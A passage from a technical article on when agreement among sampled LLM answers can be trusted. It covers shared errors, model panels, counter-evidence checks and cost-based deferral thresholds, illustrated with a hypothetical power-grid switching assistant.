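The chance that all samples are wrong is 11.8 percent for one sample, 2.1 percent for three and 2.0 percent for ten. Three samples remove almost all of the random error, but the error from stale data stays at 2 percent however many samples the software draws.

Samples can share an error because of what the model learned. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes models that failed repeatedly on particular inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite kept getting 35 × 43 wrong, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept making an unjustified unit conversion when one quantity in a word problem was 1. The prompt can also cause a shared error. If two substations each have a breaker 14 and the prompt doesn't name the substation, the model may pick the same one every time.

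Finally, the input data may be wrong. If a sensor feed froze an hour ago, or an attacker has altered it, all ten samples start from the same false line loading. The model can then reason correctly and still recommend the wrong action. A better model, or one from another company, would make the same mistake if it received the same data.

A wrong consensus requires one wrong answer to dominate. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that if a model's errors always spread evenly over at least two wrong answers, no wrong answer can get more than half the votes, so agreement above a threshold of one half would prove that the model's most likely answer is right. But when the most likely answer was wrong, it typically held between two thirds and three quarters of all the probability on wrong answers. If one wrong answer holds all of that probability, even perfect agreement can't prove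 that the most likely answer is right.

### How often unanimous answers are wrong

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took each model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer counted as self-consistent only if all 15 samples had the same meaning. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. They therefore made fewer errors overall, but an agreement rule could catch a smaller share of them.

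They also tested whether existing methods could tell self-consistent errors from right answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors. This is almost inevitable, since unanimous samples have zero entropy and any right answer with some scatter is rated more likely to be wrong. Methods that don't count votes also performed poorly, which is more informative. Average token probability scored between 0.46 and 0.63, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.53 to 0.75. The best method was a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, at 0.75 to 0.86. It requires labelled examples and access to those activations, which companies selling a model as a service rarely give.

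These models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the size comparison on the frontier models of 2026. More recent studies report unanimous errors at very different rates. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) drew five samples per question on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Claude Opus 4 was unanimous on 91.7 percent of them, and its majority answer was right on 98.0 percent of the full set. At most about 2 percent of its unanimous answers were therefore wrong. But when the models missed a question, they typically gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a stricter agreement threshold would have removed few errors.

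The rate was far higher in Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, which analysed 265,000 samples collected by 53 members of a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80 percent agreement in 77 percent of results, and its majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong in 28 percent of its high-agreement results. The rates for perfect agreement may be lower. The course members did not record which version of each model they used, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and again found that GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more often than the mini model's without being more accurate. An exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed similar overconfidence.

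Some of that agreement came from the order of the options. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, shuffling them in Ding's test lowered majority accuracy from 50 to 29 percent. The control-room assistant picks from a fixed list of actions, so its software should shuffle the list for each sample. But when *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented each question eight times with the options reordered, 17.8 to 21.5 percent of the language models' unanimous answers were still wrong.

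These rates seem to depend mainly on how hard the questions are for the model, so a control room can't borrow one from a benchmark. They also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. In its comparison of Qwen models with reasoning on and off, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* also measured how often two wrong samples for the same question matched. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this is

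$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if four of six wrong samples name one answer and the other two name another, $C$ is 14/30, or 0.47. Turning on reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons, including from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 percent. Because the errors became rarer but more alike, reasoning could raise or lower selective risk overall.

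It is still unclear why a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they tested neither. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) breaks the agreement into measurable parts but explicitly does not claim to identify a mechanism.

### Looking for evidence against a consensus

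*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a medical question-answering system that draws eight answers with written reasons. If the answers differ, the system retrieves medical texts and asks again, for up to eight rounds. If all eight agree at once, it stops, so unanimous answers get the least scrutiny. The next table shows the results with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Question set | Unanimous in the first round | Wrong among those |
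|---|---:|---:|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

The MedQA figure is 100 wrong answers out of 746. MedXpertQA contains expert-level questions on which the model did little better than guessing. If it had answered only when all eight samples agreed, it would still have answered almost 30% of them, and about 80% of those answers would have been wrong.

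The ProbeGuard system challenges each unanimous answer. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence that could contradict the answer. The system retrieves up to eight documents and adds them to the prompt, with an instruction to change the answer only if the evidence warrants it. The model then answers eight more times. The *keep rate* is the share of these new answers that match the original.

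One question described a patient who developed pneumonia after a week in hospital following a stroke. All eight answers were *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause outside hospitals, even though the question included the decisive fact of the hospital stay. The model then wrote its own queries about infections caught in hospital, and all eight new answers changed to the correct *Staphylococcus aureus*.

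Across the first three question sets, the majority answer changed in 14.0 to 26.5 percent of cases where the consensus was wrong and 3.3 to 5.5 percent where it was correct. Control tests on MedQA suggest the content of the documents caused the changes. Without documents, the instruction to reconsider changed no majority answers, and irrelevant documents changed 1.0 percent of the wrong ones. The relevant documents with a neutral instruction changed 12.0 percent of the wrong answers and 3.6 percent of the correct ones.

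The difference is real, but a simple rule based on it would achieve little. On MedQA, the challenge changed the majority for 14 of the 100 wrong answers and about 27 of the 646 right ones. Deferring these cases would lower the error rate among the remaining answers only from 13.4 to 12.2 percent, and would defer about two right answers for each wrong one. The keep rate works better as a score, because it also reflects challenges that changed only some of the eight answers. Its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.73.

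ProbeGuard also compares the reasons given. It extracts the concluding sentences from each of the eight explanations, and a separate model estimates how strongly each pair of conclusions imply each other. The idea is that explanations vary more when the samples share a mistake than when the model knows the answer. This score separated right from wrong answers only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59 on MedQA and 0.61 on the MMLU-Pro questions. One reason is that explanations can share a wrong assumption, as all eight did in the pneumonia case, where they would have appeared to support one another. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC to about 0.69 on both sets.

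The certified rule sets a threshold on the combined score using Learn-then-Test, a procedure that limits the chance of choosing a threshold whose true risk exceeds a target. At a 15 percent target, ProbeGuard answered 55.3 percent of the unanimous MedQA questions, or about a third of the whole set, and 9.0 percent of those answers were wrong. With 875 unanimous questions for setting the threshold, it answered 89.2 percent at the same target. With that many questions it could also meet a 10 percent target, but it answered only 21.9 percent of the unanimous questions, and 6.5 percent of those answers were wrong.

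The 15 percent target was lenient, because only 13.4 percent of unanimous answers were wrong before the check. The first version of the rule reduced the error rate to 9.0 percent among the answers it released, but it deferred almost half of the unanimous cases. Errors were more common in emergency medicine, where 26.2 percent of unanimous answers were wrong before the check and 19.1 percent of released answers were wrong after it. These figures are based on only 42 questions, but they should worry anyone who needs the rule to work in emergencies.

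The three models tested each had about 8 billion parameters, and all the tests used multiple-choice questions and the same question-answering system. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer much more readily than Qwen, on 54.2 percent of wrong consensuses and up to 28.3 percent of correct ones, so each model needs its own keep-rate threshold. Larger models may respond differently. In a control room, textbooks would also be less useful as counter-evidence than maintenance orders and the latest switching log, because the error may concern the state of that particular grid on that night.

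### The shared-error floor

A mistake particular to one model should be less common in others, so a panel of different models is an obvious alternative to repeated samples. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) has each member answer once and derives how often the whole panel will still give the same wrong answer. Liu calls this rate the *shared-error floor* because no agreement threshold can remove these errors.

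The formula has four inputs. $M$ is the number of members and $a$ is their average accuracy. The error correlation $\rho$ is 0 if the members err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. The shared-error rate $s$ is the chance that a member, when it errs, gives the one wrong answer that the others also tend to give.

Some questions are harder than others, so let $p$ be the chance that a member answers a particular question correctly. For that question, all $M$ members are wrong with probability $(1-p)^M$. Liu assumes that $p$ varies across questions according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with mean $a$ and a spread set by $k = 1/\rho - 1$. Let $e = 1-a$ be the average error rate. Averaging over the questions, the chance $W$ that every member is wrong is

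$$W = e \times \frac{ek+1}{k+1} \times \frac{ek+2}{k+2} \times \cdots \times \frac{ek+M-1}{k+M-1}.$$

Each factor is the chance that one more member errs, given that all the members before it did. The members also have to land on the shared wrong answer, which happens with probability $s^M$, so

$$\text{Floor} = s^M\, W.$$

If four members are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, $k$ is 2.33 and the four factors are 0.20, 0.44, 0.57 and 0.65. All four members are then wrong on 3.3 percent of questions. If the shared-error rate is 0.5, they give the same wrong answer on $0.5^4$, or about 6 percent, of those questions, so the floor is 0.2 percent of all questions. With a correlation of 0.9, the factors become 0.20, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.97. If the shared-error rate also rises to 0.95, the floor is 14 percent.

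The floor is a share of all questions, so dividing it by the coverage of a unanimous rule gives the selective risk. The next table shows coverage under the same assumptions.

| Error correlation | Shared-error rate | All four wrong | Floor | Coverage if unanimous | Selective risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.2% | 56% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 3.3% | 2.7% | 59% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 17.1% | 1.1% | 78% | 1.4% |
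| 0.9 | 0.95 | 17.1% | 13.9% | 91% | 15.3% |

In the bottom row, the panel answers 91 percent of questions but gets 15 percent of them wrong, barely better than a single member's 20 percent error rate. A panel that almost always agrees may consist of models that make the same mistakes.

The inputs have to come from labelled questions, and Liu estimates that a few hundred are enough. Across seven benchmarks, the predicted floor differed from the measured floor by 0.9 percentage points on average, using a version of the formula that allows several shared wrong answers. The version that allows only one predicted a floor of 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, a set of general-knowledge questions with ten options, where the measured floor was 14.3 percent. An average error of 0.9 points is also much larger than a floor of 0.2 percent. The formula is useful for comparing panels, but it can't show that a particular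 panel is safe enough to advise on switching.

### What unanimous panels got right

Liu tested a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and the two AIME sets contain mathematics problems ranging from grade school to competition level.

| Benchmark | Accuracy if the panel always answers | Coverage if unanimous | Accuracy if unanimous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
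| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

The perfect AIME scores cover only 16 answers in total, so the true error rate could still be as high as 17 percent. The MATH-500 result is much stronger, with about two errors in 425 unanimous answers.

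Accuracy levels off at 76.9 percent on GPQA and 70.2 percent on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA figure comes from just 26 unanimous answers, six of them marked wrong. Liu examined the six and found that two were correct but in a different format from the answer key. In the other four, the models had made the same choice for the same reason. On one question, for example, every model gave an enthalpy in kilojoules per mole, while the key gave it per gram.

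The 36.9 percent accuracy on GPQA is suspiciously low for these models, given that guessing among four options gets 25 percent. The case study also quotes free-text answers rather than option letters, so the grading may have rejected other correct answers. The plateau probably reflects some real shared errors, but its height is uncertain.

### How alike different models' errors are

Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 among repeated samples from one model, 0.52 among Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 among models from different developers. For four answers, each with an 80 percent chance of being correct, reducing the correlation from 0.68 to 0.47 would lower the chance that all four are wrong from about 11 percent to about 6 percent, still far above the 0.16 percent expected if the errors were independent.

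Tan and colleagues found a more encouraging result. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure comes from one pair of older models, and the second was five times larger than the first. Tan and colleagues used this difference between models to improve their classifier, adding a second model's activations as it processed the first model's answer. For classifiers tested on the dataset they were trained on, the AUROC for self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The method takes one pass through the second model and generates no new answers, but engineers must be able to run that model themselves.

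*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more often on wrong answers when they share a developer or base architecture, or are similar in size. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across developers. Replacing a weak model in a panel with a stronger one may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. It concludes that asking all three models adds little to asking one. Some of this correlation must come from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The result is therefore weaker evidence of shared errors on questions that already have a known answer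 when they are asked.

A control room choosing two models could use the method in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) to measure how much their errors overlap. Each model answers a question five times, which makes 25 pairs of answers. The measure is the number of pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose one model gives the wrong breaker four times and the right one once, and the other gives the same wrong breaker twice and the right one three times. Both models are wrong in eight pairs and both are right in three, which leaves 22 pairs with at least one wrong answer, so the measure is 8/22, or 0.36.

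A panel of different models can be more accurate than repeated samples from one model without giving a better deferral rule. On the 30 AIME 2024 problems, panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate, but their agreement was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower. Engineers should compare selective risk at the same coverage before replacing ten samples from one model with a panel of four models.

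Liu also proposes asking two models first and calling the other two only if the first two disagree. This matched the full panel's accuracy on five benchmarks, with as few as 2.1 calls per question. For an agreement rule, it has the same drawback as stopping early after a few matching samples, because the floor is higher when fewer members have to agree. In the table's first example, the floor for two members is 2.2 percent, about eleven times the floor for four.

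### Comparing the remedies

Asking the model to check its own answer is the easiest method, but the evidence for it is poor. When Liu had Qwen3-235B score its own twelve candidate answers, choosing the highest-scoring answer was less accurate than a majority vote on five of seven benchmarks. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged their own outputs by the same understanding they had used to produce them. The more consistent models also reproduced more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. This result gives no reason to treat a model's approval of its own work as independent evidence, although a comparison of ten models can't show that consistency causes mistakes.

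External verification compares an answer with something other than a model's opinion. In Liu's programming test, the panel's programs behaved identically on 147 of 164 tasks, but running the hidden tests revealed errors in about seven of the agreed programs. For a switching action, the equivalent could be a second reading of the line by a separate route, a check against the switching log or a simulation of the grid.

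| Remedy | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled options and reworded prompts | Agreement caused by position or wording | Misconceptions and bad input data | No extra calls if each sample gets a different version |
| Other models | Mistakes particular to one model | Misconceptions the models share, and bad data given to all of them | One answer per model, plus labelled cases to measure their overlap |
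| Comparing reasons | Identical answers with conflicting explanations | Errors with the same plausible explanation | Very low, since the samples already exist |
| Counter-evidence | Facts the model overlooked or that documents contain | Errors that no available document contradicts; it also unsettles some right answers | A median of 114 seconds on MedQA, on top of 72 for the original answers |
| External verification | Actions that fail against separate data, rules or tests | Anything the check leaves out, and errors in data it shares with the model | Engineering work to build the check and keep it current |

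External verification is the only reliable way to expose a frozen or altered sensor feed, and it works only if the check doesn't use the same feed. Engineers should therefore sort the unanimous errors in their own test cases by cause before choosing a remedy. In the thousand invented overloads, ten errors passed the ten-of-ten rule. If six came from stale data and four from a misconception specific to the model, adding three other models might catch most of the four, but those models would repeat the other six. Comparing the data's timestamp with the clock could catch all six without calling a model.

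## Choosing a threshold from the costs of error and deferral

In the thousand invented overloads, answering only when all ten samples agree leaves 2 percent of the answers wrong. Whether that is low enough depends on the cost of a wrong switching action, the cost of handing a case to an operator and how often operators get such cases wrong.

### The break-even probability

Let $q$ be the probability that an agreed answer is right, and $L$ the loss from a wrong action. Assume the operator acts on every answer the software shows, so a wrong answer always leads to a wrong action. The expected loss from answering is then $(1-q)L$.

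Deferring costs $D$, which covers the operator's time and the delay. The operator also errs with probability $h$, and a wrong action by the operator costs $L$ too, so the expected loss from deferring is $D + hL$. The system should answer when

$$(1-q)L \le D + hL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q \ge 1 - \frac{D}{L} - h.$$

Suppose a wrong action costs 10,000 and a deferral costs 20 (invented amounts, in any currency). Then $q$ must be at least $1 - 0.002 = 0.998$ if the operator is perfect, but only 0.988 if the operator errs in 1 percent of cases. The permitted error rate rises sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.2 percent, so a utility that estimates $L$ carefully but guesses $h$ misdirects its effort.

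$h$ should be the operators' error rate on the cases deferred to them, which may be harder than average. That rate also depends on what operators can see. If they read the same frozen sensor feed as the model, they may make the same mistake, and deferring gains little.

Chow's rule is the special case $h = 0$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes, where a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$. The system answers only if one class has a probability above $1-c$. The value of $c$ is $D/L$, the cost of deferring as a fraction of the cost of an error.

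Chow's rule assumes known probabilities, but *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the decision depends only on which side of the cutoff the probability falls. If $c$ is 0.2, the system answers at a probability of either 0.88 or 0.96. Engineers therefore need only good evidence that $q$ is above the break-even value, not an exact figure. Such evidence is much harder to get when the break-even value is 0.988, because a small overestimate of $q$ can reverse the decision.

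### From an agreement score to a probability

An agreement score can't be used as $q$. In the invented overloads, even perfect agreement corresponds to a $q$ of 0.98. Engineers have to estimate $q$ at each score from labelled cases, and should compare a lower confidence bound on $q$, rather than the estimate itself, with the break-even value.

Confidence that a model states as a probability needs the same check. Allahyar and colleagues report that nine of the ten top-ranked models on a public leaderboard for multiple-choice decisions were overconfident by 2.5 to 10.5 percentage points on average. Even the smallest of these errors exceeds the entire 1.2 percent allowance in the example. Their own model, GLiDE, was the best calibrated of the ten. It gave 56 percent of its answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, and 97.4 percent of those were right, still below the 98.8 percent needed in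 the example.

The next table uses two invented values of $L$ for the thousand overloads, with $D$ at 20 and $h$ at 1 percent. A deferred case costs 120 on average if a wrong action costs 10,000, and 25 if a wrong action costs 500.

| Rule | Wrong answers | Deferred | Expected loss, $L$ = 10,000 | Expected loss, $L$ = 500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer every case | 150 | 0 | 1,500,000 | 75,000 |
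| At least 8 of 10 agree | 35 | 300 | 386,000 | 25,000 |
| All 10 agree | 10 | 500 | 160,000 | 17,500 |
| Defer every case | 0 | 1,000 | 120,000 | 25,000 |

When a wrong action costs 10,000, the utility does best by not using the assistant, because unanimous answers are right 98 percent of the time and would have to be right 98.8 percent of the time to be worth releasing.

The break-even value applies to the cases at each agreement score, because a rule's overall selective accuracy can hide a group that falls below it. When a wrong action costs 500, the break-even value is 0.95. The eight-of-ten rule answers 700 cases and gets 95 percent of them right. In 500 of those cases the samples were unanimous, and 98 percent of the answers were right. In the other 200, eight or nine samples agreed, and only 87.5 percent were right. Those 200 cases should go to operators, and the ten-of-ten rule has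 the lowest total cost.

### When the remaining errors are the costly ones

A single $L$ assumes that all wrong actions do the same harm. If there are several kinds of error, let $p_j$ be the probability that the agreed answer contains an error of kind $j$, $h_j$ the probability that the operator makes such an error, and $L_j$ its cost. The system should answer when

$$\sum_j p_j L_j \le D + \sum_j h_j L_j.$$

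Now suppose that the 25 wrong answers with eight or nine matching samples fail to relieve the line, but an operator notices within minutes and each error costs 100. Suppose also that the ten unanimous errors come from an outdated breaker position, and each cuts off customers at a cost of 10,000.

Under the eight-of-ten rule, the 35 errors cost 102,500 and the 300 deferrals cost 6,000, for a total of 108,500 if operators make no mistakes. Under the ten-of-ten rule, the ten remaining errors cost 100,000 and the 500 deferrals cost 10,000, for a total of 110,000. Tightening the rule cuts the error rate from 5 to 2 percent but raises the expected loss by 1,500. If operators make one mistake of each kind in the 200 additional deferred cases, the expected loss rises by 11,600.

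The stricter rule removed only minor errors because the samples were unanimous on the serious ones. This could easily happen on a real grid, where a single change to the network can both produce the same wrong action in every sample and make that action dangerous.

Plotting the loss per answered case instead of the error rate on the risk-coverage curve fixes this. In this example, that loss rises from 146 under the eight-of-ten rule to 200 under the ten-of-ten rule, so the curve would show that tightening the threshold leaves a worse mix of answers.

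### Irreversible actions, lost time and doing nothing

$L$ depends on whether an operator can undo the action. Suppose operators catch nine of ten wrong breaker closings in time, with a loss of 100 each, and the tenth causes a loss of 10,000. The average loss is then 1,090, and with the same $D$ and an $h$ of 1 percent, the break-even value is 0.972. If nobody can undo the action, the break-even value rises to 0.988. The unanimous answers in the example, at 0.98, meet only the lower value. That value applies only if someone will notice the mistake, and an operator looking at a frozen display may see nothing wrong.

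The cost of deferring also varies between cases. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) therefore treats the rejection cost as a function $c(x)$ of the case $x$. For an overloaded line, the cost depends on how long the line can carry the current before protective equipment disconnects it. Suppose an operator's time costs 20 and losing the line costs 10,000 (again, invented figures).

| Time left | Chance of losing the line while the operator works | $D$ | Break-even $q$, if $h$ is 1% |
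|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes | 0.1% | 30 | 0.987 |
| 2 minutes | 3% | 320 | 0.958 |

The system should release a unanimous answer with two minutes left even if it should defer the same answer with fifteen. The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the rule most permissive in emergencies, when the model may also be least reliable. Wang, Wang and Yang found more wrong unanimous answers in emergency medicine than in their medical questions as a whole. A utility should therefore set the limits for each time band in advance and measure $q$ separately on urgent cases. The 0.98 in this example comes from all overloads together, and the value for urgent ones might be much lower.

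Inaction also has consequences. If "no action" is on the model's list and ten samples choose it, the agreement rule is releasing an answer like any other, and a wrong one leaves the line overloaded. Let $s$ be the probability that action is necessary. For yes-or-no decisions, Allahyar and colleagues give the rule of answering yes when

$$s \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}},$$

where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of acting unnecessarily and $C_{FN}$ the cost of failing to act. If these are 1,000 and 9,000, the system should act whenever $s$ is at least 0.10, even though the action will usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

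If deferring a case to an operator costs 100 on average, including operators' mistakes, the system should act without an operator only when $s$ is at least 0.90 and leave the line alone only when $s$ is below about 0.011. It should defer every case in between. If no operator can respond in time, the cutoff for acting falls back to 0.10. If the deferral rule doesn't specify what to do when no operator responds, the system defaults to inaction, which is the more expensive mistake in this example.

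### Different thresholds for different actions

The loss depends on the action, so one threshold for the whole list will be too strict for some actions and too lenient for others. The next table keeps $D$ at 20 and uses invented losses.

| Proposed action | Loss if wrong | Break-even $q$, perfect operator | Break-even $q$, operator errs 1% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Request a new sensor reading | 200 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
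| Close a parallel line | 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| Disconnect customers | 1,000,000 | 0.99998 | 0.98998 |

As the loss grows, $D/L$ shrinks toward zero and the break-even value approaches $1-h$, as the last column shows. When the loss is very large, the rule reduces to checking whether the model is at least as reliable as the operator. High stakes alone don't justify barring the model from an action, because the operator's mistakes cause the same loss.

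A utility still has good reasons to bar some actions however high the score. Operators rarely disconnect customers, so the utility may have only a few dozen labelled cases, far too few to show that $q$ is 0.99. Operators may also be much more careful with these actions, for example by having a second person confirm them, so the 1 percent error rate for routine switching may not apply.

Inaccurate probability estimates are a second reason to use separate thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the control-room assistant's samples tend to agree on the first action in its list whether or not it is right, that action needs a higher agreement threshold, even if wrongly choosing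 it is no worse than wrongly choosing another.

*Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (Cherifi, 2026) describes language-model software that diagnoses and repairs faults at charging stations. The software sorts actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | High-voltage switching, overriding thermal protection | A person, at any confidence score |
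| Elevated | Ending a charging session, changing the power level, updating firmware | A person must confirm, even at a high score |
| Standard | Resetting a protocol state, retrying a connection | The software may act alone at a score of 0.90 or above |

Firmware updates need confirmation because a failed one can leave the equipment unusable. The software may not act alone on a separate list of equipment and functions, including grid protection relays and emergency stops. Even in the standard tier, fixed safety checks run before every action, and the software may take at most three similar actions in five minutes. That limit also makes sense for the control room because it keeps the software from repeating a mistake dozens of times.

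The design of the score is less convincing. It combines signals such as the past success of a repair and the absence of hedging language, and it falls if an action involves safety-critical parts. A score of 0.88 could therefore mean an uncertain diagnosis with a harmless repair or a confident diagnosis with a dangerous one. Keeping the probability $q$ and the loss $L$ separate avoids this confusion. The paper is also inconsistent about its cutoff, since in a second table the software may act on scores between 0.85 and 0.90 if it notifies an operator.

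In a test on 18,000 labelled incidents, the software resolved 78 percent without help. Cherifi reports a false-positive rate of 3.8 percent for the software and 6 percent for human experts. If these are error rates among the actions taken, the break-even formula would favour the software however large the loss from an error, even for high-voltage switching. But the 3.8 percent is an average over faults that mostly don't involve critical actions, so it can't justify lifting the ban on those actions. Cherifi also founded the company behind the system and ran the evaluation alone, without field data. The tiers are a good template, but the paper offers little evidence that 0.90 is the right threshold for anyone else.

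### A price or a fixed limit

Many people who run critical systems would object to the whole calculation because nobody can credibly price a blackout that shuts down a hospital. Two honest estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred. Expected loss also counts one loss of 10 million the same as a thousand losses of 10,000, although a utility might survive only the smaller losses.

The loss assigned to an error matters more when the operators make fewer mistakes. If they err in 1 percent of cases, raising the loss from 10,000 to 1,000,000 moves the break-even value only from 0.988 to 0.990. With perfect operators, the same change lowers the permitted error rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000, which makes the objection serious.

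The usual alternative is to fix an error limit. Engineers choose the highest selective risk they will accept and use the most lenient threshold that meets it, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did with their 1 percent target for photographs. Cherifi gives a formula of this kind but sets the score bands without stating the limit behind them. Engineers can also limit the number of deferrals. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets maximum rejection rates and then looks for the best ranking of cases, which avoids estimating costs. This suits a control room with too few staff, but it does not limit errors.

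A fixed limit is easier to explain to a regulator and doesn't require anyone to price a death. It still implies a price, though. Rearranging the break-even formula gives

$$L = \frac{D}{1-q-h}.$$

If a utility has perfect operators and a deferral cost of 20, then requiring a $q$ of 0.999 amounts to treating a wrong action as if it costs 20,000. If that cost seems far too low for the actions concerned, the threshold is too lenient.

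If the operators err in 1 percent of cases, no positive loss is consistent with that demand. The utility would be sending operators cases that the software gets right more often than they do. It might have good reasons, such as keeping a person accountable or believing that operators' mistakes are less serious, but it would be accepting more errors in return.

For routine, reversible actions, staff can probably estimate the loss from an error to within a factor of a few, so a threshold derived from costs is better than a round number. For actions that could cause a catastrophe, a limit on the chance of a severe event is easier to defend. Staff can check whether that limit makes sense by calculating the loss it implies for such an event.

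### Qualifying the software and its reviewers together

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, combine a required level of reliability with a cost calculation. Their framework, READY, evaluates an AI agent together with the people who review its work. If $\phi$ is coverage and $R$ is selective risk, the reliability of the combined system is

$$\phi(1-R) + (1-\phi)(1-h).$$

In the thousand overloads, with operators who err in 1 percent of deferred cases, this is 96.2 percent for the eight-of-ten rule, 98.5 percent for the ten-of-ten rule and 99 percent if operators handle every case. READY chooses the cheapest rule that reaches the target, counting both the agent's running costs and the reviewers' time. It would choose the ten-of-ten rule for a 98 percent target and would have to defer every case for a 99 percent target.

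The framework then freezes the chosen rule and tests it on labelled cases that were not used to choose it. The rule qualifies only if a 95 percent lower bound on its reliability meets the target.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the agent had to determine whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The authors used half of the cases to choose the thresholds and the other half to test them. Each agent stated a confidence with its answer, and cases below the threshold counted as going to a reviewer. No reviewers took part; the authors assumed they would get 90 percent of those cases right.

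| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Reliability (lower bound) | Qualifies at 76%? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% (82.6%) | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% (79.7%) | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% (72.5%) | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% (90.0%) | Only with full review |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence values were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The size of the difference in review is uncertain because both rules overshot the target and the models' coarse confidence values limited the choice of threshold.

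This limitation was severe for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used only five distinct confidence values. No threshold short of full review met the requirement on the first half of the cases. An agreement score from ten samples has at most ten values, so a control room that uses one could have the same problem.

The framework also gives the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each rule would still qualify, which was 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5 and 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4. This is probably its most useful output for a utility, which can check whether its operators are that accurate instead of assuming it. Because reviewers were assumed to be 90 percent accurate and the agents' accepted answers were less accurate than that, no rule could exceed 90 percent reliability. At a target of 85 percent, every system needed review in more than 90 percent of cases.

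A 76 percent target is far too low for switching power lines, and reliability gives a harmless error the same weight as a blackout. Chatrath and colleagues therefore allow an additional limit on severity, though their clinical test used reliability alone. One version limits the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, which still requires assigning a loss to each outcome. Another limits the probability of a specified severe event, so the utility only has to define the event. The utility would then need enough labelled cases to show that the event is rare. Even if none occurred in 375 test cases, the true rate could be as high as 0.8 percent at 95 percent confidence.

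## Testing a threshold on labelled cases

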